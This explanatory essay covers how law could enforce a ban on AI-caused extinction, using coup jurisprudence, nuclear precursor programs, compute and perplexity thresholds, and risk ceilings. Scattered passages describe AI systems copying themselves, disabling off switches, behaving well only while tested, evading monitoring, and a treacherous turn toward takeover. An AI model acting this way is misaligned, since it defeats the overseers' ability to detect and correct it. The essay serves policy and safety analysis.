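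One of the judges, Yaqub Ali, wrote that while a usurper controls the means of coercion, "the people and the Courts are silenced temporarily". Once the usurper loses that control, he argued, the state should try him for treason, and "this alone will serve as a deterrent". The threat is real only for a ruler who expects to lose power, because one who could never lose it would never face trial.

Even then, the court could not undo everything. Yahya's government had written the rules for the election that produced its successor, so cancelling all its acts would have undermined the elected government too. The judges therefore let many of those acts stand, including completed transactions and measures needed for the ordinary running of the state.

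The Jilani ruling affected how the generals described the next coup but did not prevent it. In 1977 the army removed the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, but was careful to say that it had suspended parts of the constitution, not abolished it. When the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to Bhutto's detention, the army removed the chief justice within two days. The remaining judges accepted the coup as a necessity.

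Courts can sometimes constrain a government that has taken power unlawfully. In 2001, Fiji's Court of Appeal ruled that the constitution had survived a coup in 2000, and the interim government accepted the ruling and held elections. Mahmud observes that usurpers usually let the courts survive and even rule on the validity of the new regime, apparently because a favourable judgment is useful to them. A ruler who needs the cooperation of judges, officials and foreign lenders has a reason to comply with court rulings. Under permanent disempowerment, those in power would not need such cooperation, or could get it without conceding anything.

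Mahmud lists four options for a court after a successful coup: accept it, declare it invalid, resign, or refuse to decide because the question is political. None of them removes the ruler. Enforcement becomes possible again when a rival army, an election or a popular revolt shifts power back, but then the loss of power was not permanent.

### Proving that a loss is permanent

Unlike extinction, permanent disempowerment does not happen at a definite moment, because whether it is permanent depends on everything that happens afterward. A prosecutor would have to prove that no revolt, technical failure or change of heart would ever return power to people.

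Judges have struggled with much easier questions. In Dosso they only had to decide whether a coup had succeeded, and the man they thought had succeeded was out of power the next day. The judges in Jilani criticised that decision as premature. But waiting longer does not settle whether a regime will last, since Ayub Khan's rule lasted more than ten years and then ended after a few months of protest.

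The Cyprus court suggested another test in the Liasi case, in which police constables challenged their dismissal by a police chief the usurpers had appointed. A coup could become lawful if people accepted it, even tacitly, through a long and conscious silence. But if a government can stop any protest before it starts, people will be silent whether or not they accept the coup.

A conviction for permanently disempowering humanity also cannot be both correct and enforceable against a ruler who holds power. Suppose a court convicts the ruler and police officers take the ruler to prison. People have then regained power over the ruler, so the disempowerment was not permanent and the verdict is false. If the verdict is true, people cannot regain that power, and the police will either do nothing or arrest the judge.

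Better drafting does not remove the paradox. A legislature could use Sienicki and Sienicki's test of whether any realistic means of restoring human control remains, which a court could assess from present evidence. But a court that the police still obey is such a means, so any court able to enforce the ban would have to find that it had not been broken. The legislature could instead forbid any loss of human control that lasts longer than a year. Prosecutors could prove that offence, and courts could punish it once people regained control. But courts could not punish it if people never regained control, which is the case the ban was written for.

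### Punishing losses that people can reverse

Courts can still punish people who cause a partial or temporary loss of control, including those who intended a permanent one, if the attempt fails. In February 1988, part of the army of Bophuthatswana, a territory that apartheid South Africa had declared independent, arrested its president and appointed a new one. South African troops restored the old government, which put the coup's leader and 194 others on trial for treason. Similarly, a court could punish a company whose AI system had seized a power grid for a day, or a minister who had secretly tried to make an automated police force loyal to himself.

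The risk of such a trial can deter people. Suppose a plotter values success at *G*, would lose *L* from punishment after failing, and succeeds with probability *s*. The attempt looks worthwhile only if *s* × *G* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *L*, so *s* must exceed *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the punishment is nine times as bad as success is good, the plotter needs a better than 90% chance of success. Few conspiracies that depend on hundreds of nervous officers have that good a chance, but one that relied on loyal machines might.

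The same threat becomes dangerous once a coup has started. Each extra percentage point of success is then worth a hundredth of *G* + *L* to the plotter, because it makes the prize more likely and prison less likely. With the punishment in this example, that is ten times what it would be with no punishment. A plotter in the middle of a coup therefore has a strong reason to arrest the judges, disarm every rival and make the takeover as hard to reverse as possible. The state could offer lighter sentences to plotters who surrender early, but that would also make people less afraid to attempt a coup.

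Punishing reversible losses does less against gradual disempowerment than against coups, because a failed coup is already a crime, while a company that automates its management is usually acting within the law. For courts to intervene while they still had the power, a legislature would first have to make some of those handovers illegal.

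## Enforcing against warning signs instead of the outcome

Even if no court can act after extinction or permanent disempowerment, officials can still act on events that tend to happen earlier. A precursor indicator is an earlier event of this kind that people can observe and use to trigger enforcement.

In an earth dam, for example, seeping water can carry soil away and open a channel, until the dam collapses and floods the town below. An engineer who knows this sequence can pick a step that is easy to observe, such as the flow of water at the foot of the dam. The law can then require the owner to lower the reservoir when the flow reaches a trigger level, say ten litres a second. If the owner refuses, a court can punish the refusal before the dam collapses.

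An early link, such as heavy rain, leaves plenty of time to respond but usually doesn't lead to a dam collapse, while a late link, such as a visible breach, is much better evidence but leaves only minutes. The sign also has to come early enough for the response to take effect. If lowering the reservoir takes a week, a sign that appears two days before the collapse comes too late.

Engineers learned which flows are dangerous partly from dams that failed. Nobody can learn from human extinction that way, so our understanding of the last steps from warning sign to extinction has to come from theory.

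### Core damage and its precursors

Nuclear safety has the most developed system of this kind. Regulators most want to prevent a large release of radioactive material. This normally happens only if the fuel in the reactor core overheats and melts and the containment building around it also leaks. Regulators therefore use core damage as a stand-in for the release. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment held and little radiation escaped.

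Core damage happens too rarely for engineers to learn much from it, so they also study the events that could lead to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale attempt to study these events with fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from core damage and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and works forward through each safety system that might succeed or fail. Once engineers have put a probability on each branch, they can calculate how close a real mishap came to core damage.

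The commission has made such calculations since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. Analysts review the incidents that plants report and estimate the probability that each would have led to core damage. An incident counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

When an accident sequence has begun, the analysts take every failure that occurred as given and use normal failure probabilities for everything else. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The other generator worked, but it had a one in 20 chance of failing. If it had failed, the operators would have had a one in 50 chance of not restoring power before the core overheated. The score is 1/20 × 1/50, or one in a thousand, which is just high enough to make the incident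 a significant precursor.

When equipment is broken but no accident begins, the score is the extra risk of core damage over the time the fault lasts. Suppose a broken pump raises a plant's yearly probability of core damage from one in 100,000 to ten in 100,000, and nobody notices for 73 days, a fifth of a year. The extra risk is 9/100,000 × 1/5, or 18 in a million, which is 18 times the cut-off of one in a million.

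In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The program put the probability of core damage at about six in a thousand. A precursor score carries no penalty by itself, but the commission's inspectors grade faults on a similar scale, with thresholds at one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and supervise a plant more closely at each threshold. The commission kept Davis-Besse shut until 2004 and later fined its operator more than $5 million, although nobody had been hurt.

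An earlier incident at the same plant shows what can happen when no one is required to act on a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and shut off the emergency cooling, but noticed in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to alert other plants, but no alert reached them. Eighteen months later, the same valve failure and operator mistake melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

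Jackson and colleagues doubt that regulators can transfer these methods to AI without major changes. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, make decisions through processes people cannot easily inspect, and can fail in ways that hide the error.

AI also has no agreed equivalent of core damage. One candidate is losing the ability to shut a system down. But core damage leaves the regulator intact, whereas a government that cannot shut down an AI system may also be unable to enforce anything against it. The indicator for AI probably has to be an earlier event.

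### What officials could measure

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest warning sign to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can compare the estimate with the chips and electricity the developer uses. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of proposals that first appeared in 2023, recommends a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly the number used to train ChatGPT. Only a new multinational institution could exceed that limit. Regulators would watch for danger, raise an alarm and halt development. They would also hold drills to find out how long it takes to stop a training run, because a warning has to come at least that long before the danger.

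Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Many companies therefore use capability thresholds, meaning that they name an ability in advance and set out what they must do if a model has it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. A tester might ask novices to simulate key steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, OpenAI's framework says that if a model reaches a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

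A capability test measures something closer to the harm than a count of operations does, but testers can run it only once a model exists. They can also miss an ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Miotti objects that the tests would need a complete list of dangerous scenarios, which nobody has, and that they allow development to continue until an auditor proves danger. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track for the role that companies and governments expected them to play.

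Officials could also watch what systems do. The red-lines campaign lists two examples: AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing control of them. The first is partly about capability, since it covers a system that could copy itself but never has. An actual attempt is stronger evidence of danger, but it may come too late, because a system that has spread to computers outside its developer's control may already be beyond enforcement. Testers can look for attempts earlier by giving a model the chance to copy itself or disable its off switch inside a sealed environment.

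The speed of AI-driven research is another possible trigger, because AI that improves AI could shorten the time between a warning and a catastrophe. OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes two signs that AI-driven research has reached a critical level. The leading indicator is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Waiting several months makes a false alarm less likely, but at that pace the company would build several more generations during the wait.

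### Missed dangers and false alarms

Suppose regulators test 1,000 AI systems, of which ten are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Only about 15% of the flagged systems are dangerous, even though the test is right about 95% of the time. This is because a small error rate among the 990 safe systems produces more flags than a high success rate among the ten dangerous ones.

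If regulators halt everything the test flags, they stop five or six safe systems for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile if failing to stop a dangerous system does more than about six times as much harm as stopping a safe one. For extinction the ratio is far higher, so false alarms alone are a weak argument against the test. But they also weaken political support for it. Companies will protest publicly when regulators halt their safe products, and after 50 such cases a legislature may well raise or abolish the trigger level.

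The missed system is a bigger problem. A tax authority that catches 90% of fraud is doing very well, because the fraud it misses costs money that it may recover later. But if each of the ten dangerous systems could end humanity, the test has to catch all ten. If it has an independent one in ten chance of missing each, the probability of catching them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

A second test can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose it is equally accurate and its errors are independent. If regulators halt any system that either test flags, the expected number of misses falls from one to 0.1, but false alarms rise to about 97. If they halt only systems that both tests flag, false alarms fall to two or three, but expected misses rise to almost two. However, two tests of the same model are seldom independent. A system that behaves well because it recognises that it is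 being tested could pass both.

### How indicators wear out

An indicator can be accurate when officials adopt it and useless a few years later. One reason is that scores reach a ceiling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, random guessing yields 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot go much above 93%. A trigger at 95% would therefore never go off, however capable the model, while one at 85% would have gone off for GPT-4 but could not have distinguished it from its much stronger successors.

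Compute limits become less effective over time because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the operations needed fell by a factor of four each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ next year and about 6 × 10²⁴ the year after.

This has already weakened legal limits. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets its threshold at 10²⁵. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier.

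| Training operations | Source of the line | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Miotti's proposal | Only a multinational institution may train the model |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | The model counts as a frontier model, which brings transparency duties |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The European threshold is also more flexible, because a developer can try to rebut the presumption and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if it considers that model just as risky.

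Anthropic had supported California's training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says that relying on that threshold alone can miss capable models, and that it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

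A lower compute threshold produces more false alarms. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued on 30 November that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about 100 times below the compute of leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic weakened the first claim four days later by disclosing that some of its leading models had used less than a tenth of the compute Sacks had claimed. A rule that covers only large developers would avoid much of the burden on smaller ones.

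The disclosure is also a problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a plan that would let companies publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a leading model, smaller clusters that nobody watches may soon be enough too. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest ones may have used more operations.

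Indicators also become less reliable as companies change their behaviour to stay below them. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to draft a limit that is hard to evade this way. They want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, which gives companies a reason to relabel that work as something else. Counting everything an AI company does towards the limit would remove that reason, but it would also restrict safety research. They therefore exempt some activities and, in doubtful cases, would rather count harmless work than exempt work that speeds up progress.

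### A limit based on prediction

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested another measure, perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use it to compare models and include it in shared safety standards.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the piece that actually comes next at position *i*, its average loss over *N* pieces is

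*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower number means better prediction.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which each company would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Reaching a limit before then would trigger a pause, but each company would be enforcing the rule against itself.

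A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a compute limit when developers find a more efficient way to pretrain. They can then reach the same perplexity with fewer operations, so a compute limit would let them train a stronger model, while a perplexity limit would still apply. This advantage has become important. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, examined figures from OpenAI's tests of 13 models on code from the company's own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

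Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A falling limit on perplexity would have caught GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's own figures support the objection, since they show little difference between GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

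Kaplan also warns that companies could easily game the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice a missing letter, but subtler tricks would be harder to spot, especially since perplexity already varies with how a developer divides text into pieces.

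A limit could also push companies towards more dangerous methods. If it restricts only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that a model learns aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Like Pachocki, Kaplan has a commercial interest in which limits the industry adopts, but this objection draws on problems at Kaplan's own company.

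To estimate how much a limit would still achieve, Ivanov compared the capability, perplexity and release dates of 19 models with published weights. At a fixed perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect might be smaller, because companies would work harder on everything the cap does not cover. Still, halving the speed would double the time officials have to respond to any other warning sign.

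Kaplan would add three measures: the model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to game all of these than perplexity alone. But as with the two tests above, a rule that halts development when any one measure crosses a threshold will also halt more systems that are safe.

### If no warning comes

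These triggers all depend on a dangerous system passing through an earlier stage that people can observe. One of the most important disagreements about AI risk is whether it would.

There may be a warning before a catastrophe because abilities usually build up over several generations of models. A system able to defeat all human opposition would probably come after systems that could do parts of the job, and some of those might try and fail in public. Kaplan notes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so they need not be completely surprised by the next one. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island is also some evidence for expecting a warning, since it had a close precursor. But investigators saw that precursor as important only after the accident, and they can always search the past for an incident that resembles the disaster they are explaining.

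Steady progress can produce a sudden danger. Suppose a takeover requires ten steps and fails if any of them fails. A system that succeeds at each step half the time completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. At 70% per step it succeeds in about 3% of attempts, and at 90% in about 35%. Someone watching only for successful takeovers would see almost nothing until late, while tests of the separate steps would show steady improvement throughout. That is a good reason to base indicators on the steps, but testers would have to know what the steps are. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

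A system might also hide the warning signs. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak because it expects people to stop it otherwise, and acts against them once they no longer can. In that case, good behaviour would be no evidence of safety. One reply is that a system has to develop the ability to conceal, so early systems should do it badly and researchers should catch some of them. This is why researchers measure how well models evade monitoring. These tests work only while the testers are better at detecting concealment than the model is at concealing, and the testers may not notice when that changes.

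Even a genuine warning can come too late. Suppose an indicator goes off when a catastrophe is a year away at the current rate of progress, and governments need six months to agree on a halt. If progress became seven times faster, as the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss did, the year would shrink to less than two months, so governments would need to have agreed on the response beforehand.

Evidence from today's models cannot settle the disagreement, which is about how a system able to take control from humanity would behave beforehand. No model has yet had that ability. If such a system gave no warning sign, officials could stop it only by setting a limit low enough to exclude every dangerous system. Miotti's cap was an attempt at this, but the safety margin of a compute cap shrinks as training becomes more efficient. In the example of 1,000 systems, the equivalent is to halt all of them,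 the 990 safe ones along with the ten dangerous ones.

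## Enforcing a ceiling on the probability of extinction

If regulators cannot wait for extinction or count on a warning sign, they could limit the probability of extinction directly. The rule "do not cause human extinction" would become "do not run a risk of human extinction above *p*". Such a limit is a risk threshold, the maximum permitted probability of a stated harm for a given activity and period. A developer would break the rule by taking too large a risk, so the violation would occur while courts and inspectors still existed to respond.

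Police can enforce a speed limit with a radar gun, but no instrument measures the probability that an AI system will kill everyone. Enforcing a ceiling on that probability therefore depends on somebody estimating the risk and persuading a court that the estimate is right.

### What the number covers

A ceiling of one in 10,000 is ambiguous unless the law also states the unit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the units that other industries use. US aviation rules allow a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing, and nuclear regulators measure risk per reactor-year. For AI, the law could set the ceiling per system, per developer or per year.

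Developers could exploit some of these choices. If the ceiling applied to each system, a company could release ten models instead of one and take ten times the risk. If it applied to each developer, the company could set up ten subsidiaries. A yearly ceiling for the whole industry would close both gaps, but someone would then have to divide the permitted risk among companies. A yearly period can also miss slow harms. A group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so an estimate covering only the 12 months after a model's release would leave out the attack.

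The law also has to state which risks count toward the same ceiling. US regulators of rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the dangers from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. If a law on AI set a separate ceiling for each route to extinction, the total permitted risk would grow whenever somebody identified a new route.

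The rule must also specify whether the ceiling applies to the risk before or after safeguards. Suppose a model would have a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, and its safeguards fail one time in 1,000. The remaining risk is one in 100,000. A ceiling of one in 10,000 would ban this model if it applied before safeguards and allow it if it applied after them. Counting the safeguards is fairer to a careful developer, but the result then depends on how well they work. If they actually fail one time in ten, the remaining risk is one in 1,000, ten times the ceiling.

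Many AI companies now measure marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies compare a model with human performance, while others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's. They warn that total risk could rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, the permitted risk after 25 models is almost 11 times what it was, even though each increase was small. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies may count the systems they expect from competitors, each can justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will too.

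### Weighing the cost of stopping

One way to choose the ceiling is to compare the benefit lost by stopping a project with the expected loss from going ahead. Let *C* be the benefit that people give up if the project stops, *L* the loss from extinction, and *q* the probability that the project causes it. Going ahead carries an expected loss of *q* × *L*, so stopping is better whenever *q* is greater than *C*/*L*.

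Suppose an AI project would produce benefits worth $1 trillion, and that each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million. The loss from extinction is then $80 quadrillion, and *C*/*L* is one in 80,000. A regulator who accepted these figures would stop the project if its probability of causing extinction were any higher than that.

The ceiling depends heavily on what *C* includes. If a halt only delayed the benefits by a year while the developer made the system safer, a 5% discount rate would put the cost of stopping at about $50 billion, and the ceiling would fall to one in 1.6 million. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery supports a higher ceiling, which could be as high as 90% if the project might give everyone now alive centuries of extra life and only their interests count.

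The ceiling depends even more on who counts in *L*. Extinction would also prevent all later births. If each of those future lives has the same value as a present one, the ceiling falls as follows.

| Lives counted, present and future | Ceiling for a $1 trillion benefit |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in 80,000 |
| 800 billion | 1 in 8 million |
| 80 trillion | 1 in 800 million |
| 10 quadrillion | 1 in 100 billion |

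As the number of future people grows without limit, the ceiling falls towards zero, and the rule would forbid the project if it carried any risk at all. Some people avoid this result by denying that never being born harms anyone. Others discount future losses. At a discount rate of 1% a year, with generations of eight billion following one another every 30 years, the total loss is only about four times the loss of the present generation, and the ceiling is about one in 300,000. Future people might also benefit from the project, which would raise *C*, but if a halt only delays the project, most of them lose nothing, so *C* hardly grows while *L* becomes enormous.

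The physicist Adrian Kent found that almost nobody had seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) discusses an early answer from Arthur Compton, a leader of the US atomic bomb project. In a published interview, Compton reportedly recalled that he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe, such as setting fire to the atmosphere, had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, believed that Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too large.

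Kent derives a ceiling from the limits that governments already set on deaths from radiation. To be consistent with those limits, the ceiling on the probability of a catastrophe could be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion, even if future generations counted for nothing. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) starts from airline safety instead. He estimates that about one commercial flight in ten million has a serious accident, and offers that rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

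| Proposed ceiling | Probability | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| *C*/*L*, in the illustration | 1 in 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Compton, as reported | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| Price | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Kent | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 0.000008 a year |

In the comparison with airlines, an airline accepts its risk on every flight, but Price's figure doesn't specify whether an AI company would accept the risk once per model, per year or per use.

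### Ignoring the exact probability

*Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon 2017) adopts the philosopher Henry Shue's rule that, above a minimal level of likelihood, people can and should ignore a danger's probability entirely if three conditions hold. The possible loss must be massive. The likelihood must be significant because people understand the mechanism well and the conditions for it are building up. Prevention must not cost too much, given the size of the loss and the other demands on people's money.

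Climate change fits the rule well. Physicists know how greenhouse gases trap heat, and the gases are accumulating, so a government can act without knowing whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 5%.

For many dangers, Shue's rule and the *C*/*L* rule give the same result. The figures above would justify giving up $80 trillion to avoid a one-in-1,000 risk of extinction, and $800 trillion to avoid a one-in-100 risk. A project worth $1 trillion fails at either risk, so the exact probability does not matter. The rules give different results when the probability is tiny or nobody understands the mechanism.

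A tiny probability can produce absurd results under *C*/*L*, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy a trillion future lives unless you hand over your wallet. If the threatened loss is big enough, the rule requires you to hand it over, however unlikely the story. Shue's rule avoids this problem because the stranger hasn't described a mechanism that anybody understands. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that leading researchers give are far from tiny.

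The condition about mechanisms is harder to meet for AI than for the climate. Biologists know how an engineered pathogen could spread, so an AI model that helps people make one might meet the condition. But researchers disagree about whether and how an AI system would escape human control and kill everyone. If that disagreement means the condition is not met, Shue's rule does not require action, and people get the least protection from poorly understood dangers.

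Courts may find the rule easier to apply than a numerical limit, because judges often hear experts argue about whether a mechanism is real but have no practice in deciding whether a risk is above or below one in 80,000. However, "minimal" and "excessive" are vague. A developer could not tell in advance whether its project was legal, and a penalty deters less when nobody knows what triggers it.

### How permitted risks add up

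Suppose a law lets each AI system have a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, and developers release 1,000 systems that are each at that limit, with independent risks. The probability that at least one causes extinction is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, which is nearly 1,000 times the ceiling for a single system. No court could punish the developers, because they all complied with the law.

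Small risks also add up over time. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, which McKinnon notes comes to about 9.5% over a century.

The calculation for AI, which gives a total risk of 9.5%, assumes that the 1,000 systems' risks are independent. If all the systems were copies of one design, with a one in 10,000 chance of a shared fatal flaw, the total risk would stay close to one in 10,000. Real systems share some methods and training data, so the total probably lies between these two figures. It could also exceed 9.5% if systems that were safe on their own became dangerous together.

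A legislature could instead set a total risk and divide it among systems. If it accepted a 1% risk of extinction over a century, it could permit about one in 10,000 a year. With 1,000 new systems a year, each could have a risk of one in ten million, the same as Price's figure. But if developers released 10,000 systems, the same total would allow each only one in 100 million. Regulators would have to predict the number of systems or hand out a fixed quantity of risk, as some governments do with pollution permits. A fixed quantity would favour companies already in the market, and it would not work unless other countries agreed on their shares.

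AI companies have not attempted this. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the companies' safety policies tend to judge each kind of risk separately and usually omit criteria for accepting the total risk, even for a single model.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A developer might submit a report that puts the risk of its system at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a regulator should not take such a number at face value. The report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

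*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

The report gives only *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument, which accounts for nearly all of the total risk. That total is about a thousand times the reported risk.

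A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. An analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of them if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though patients' lives depend on the arithmetic.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb knew the relevant physics but left an important reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999, a calculation error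 destroyed a NASA Mars probe because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

Safety reports for particle colliders contain mistakes too. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Dar and colleagues calculated a risk below two in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years, and said it would be safe to run for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million decades, and 50 million times two in 100 million is one. As Kent points out, their calculation was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time.

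The Large Hadron Collider shows how hard it is to establish that a risk falls below a strict ceiling. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the ceiling is about one in 6.5 million, given the 6.5 billion people alive when Ord and colleagues wrote. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the probability of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a further argument, because nobody knew what to expect if the physics was mistaken.

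An extremely low estimate does not help, because the chance that physicists have misunderstood something relevant limits how confident anyone can be. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the collider. The chance of a relevant misunderstanding is far higher than that. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* points out that in ordinary research, scientists often dismiss an idea that has a 1% chance of being right, but when they are trying to rule out a global catastrophe, even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high.

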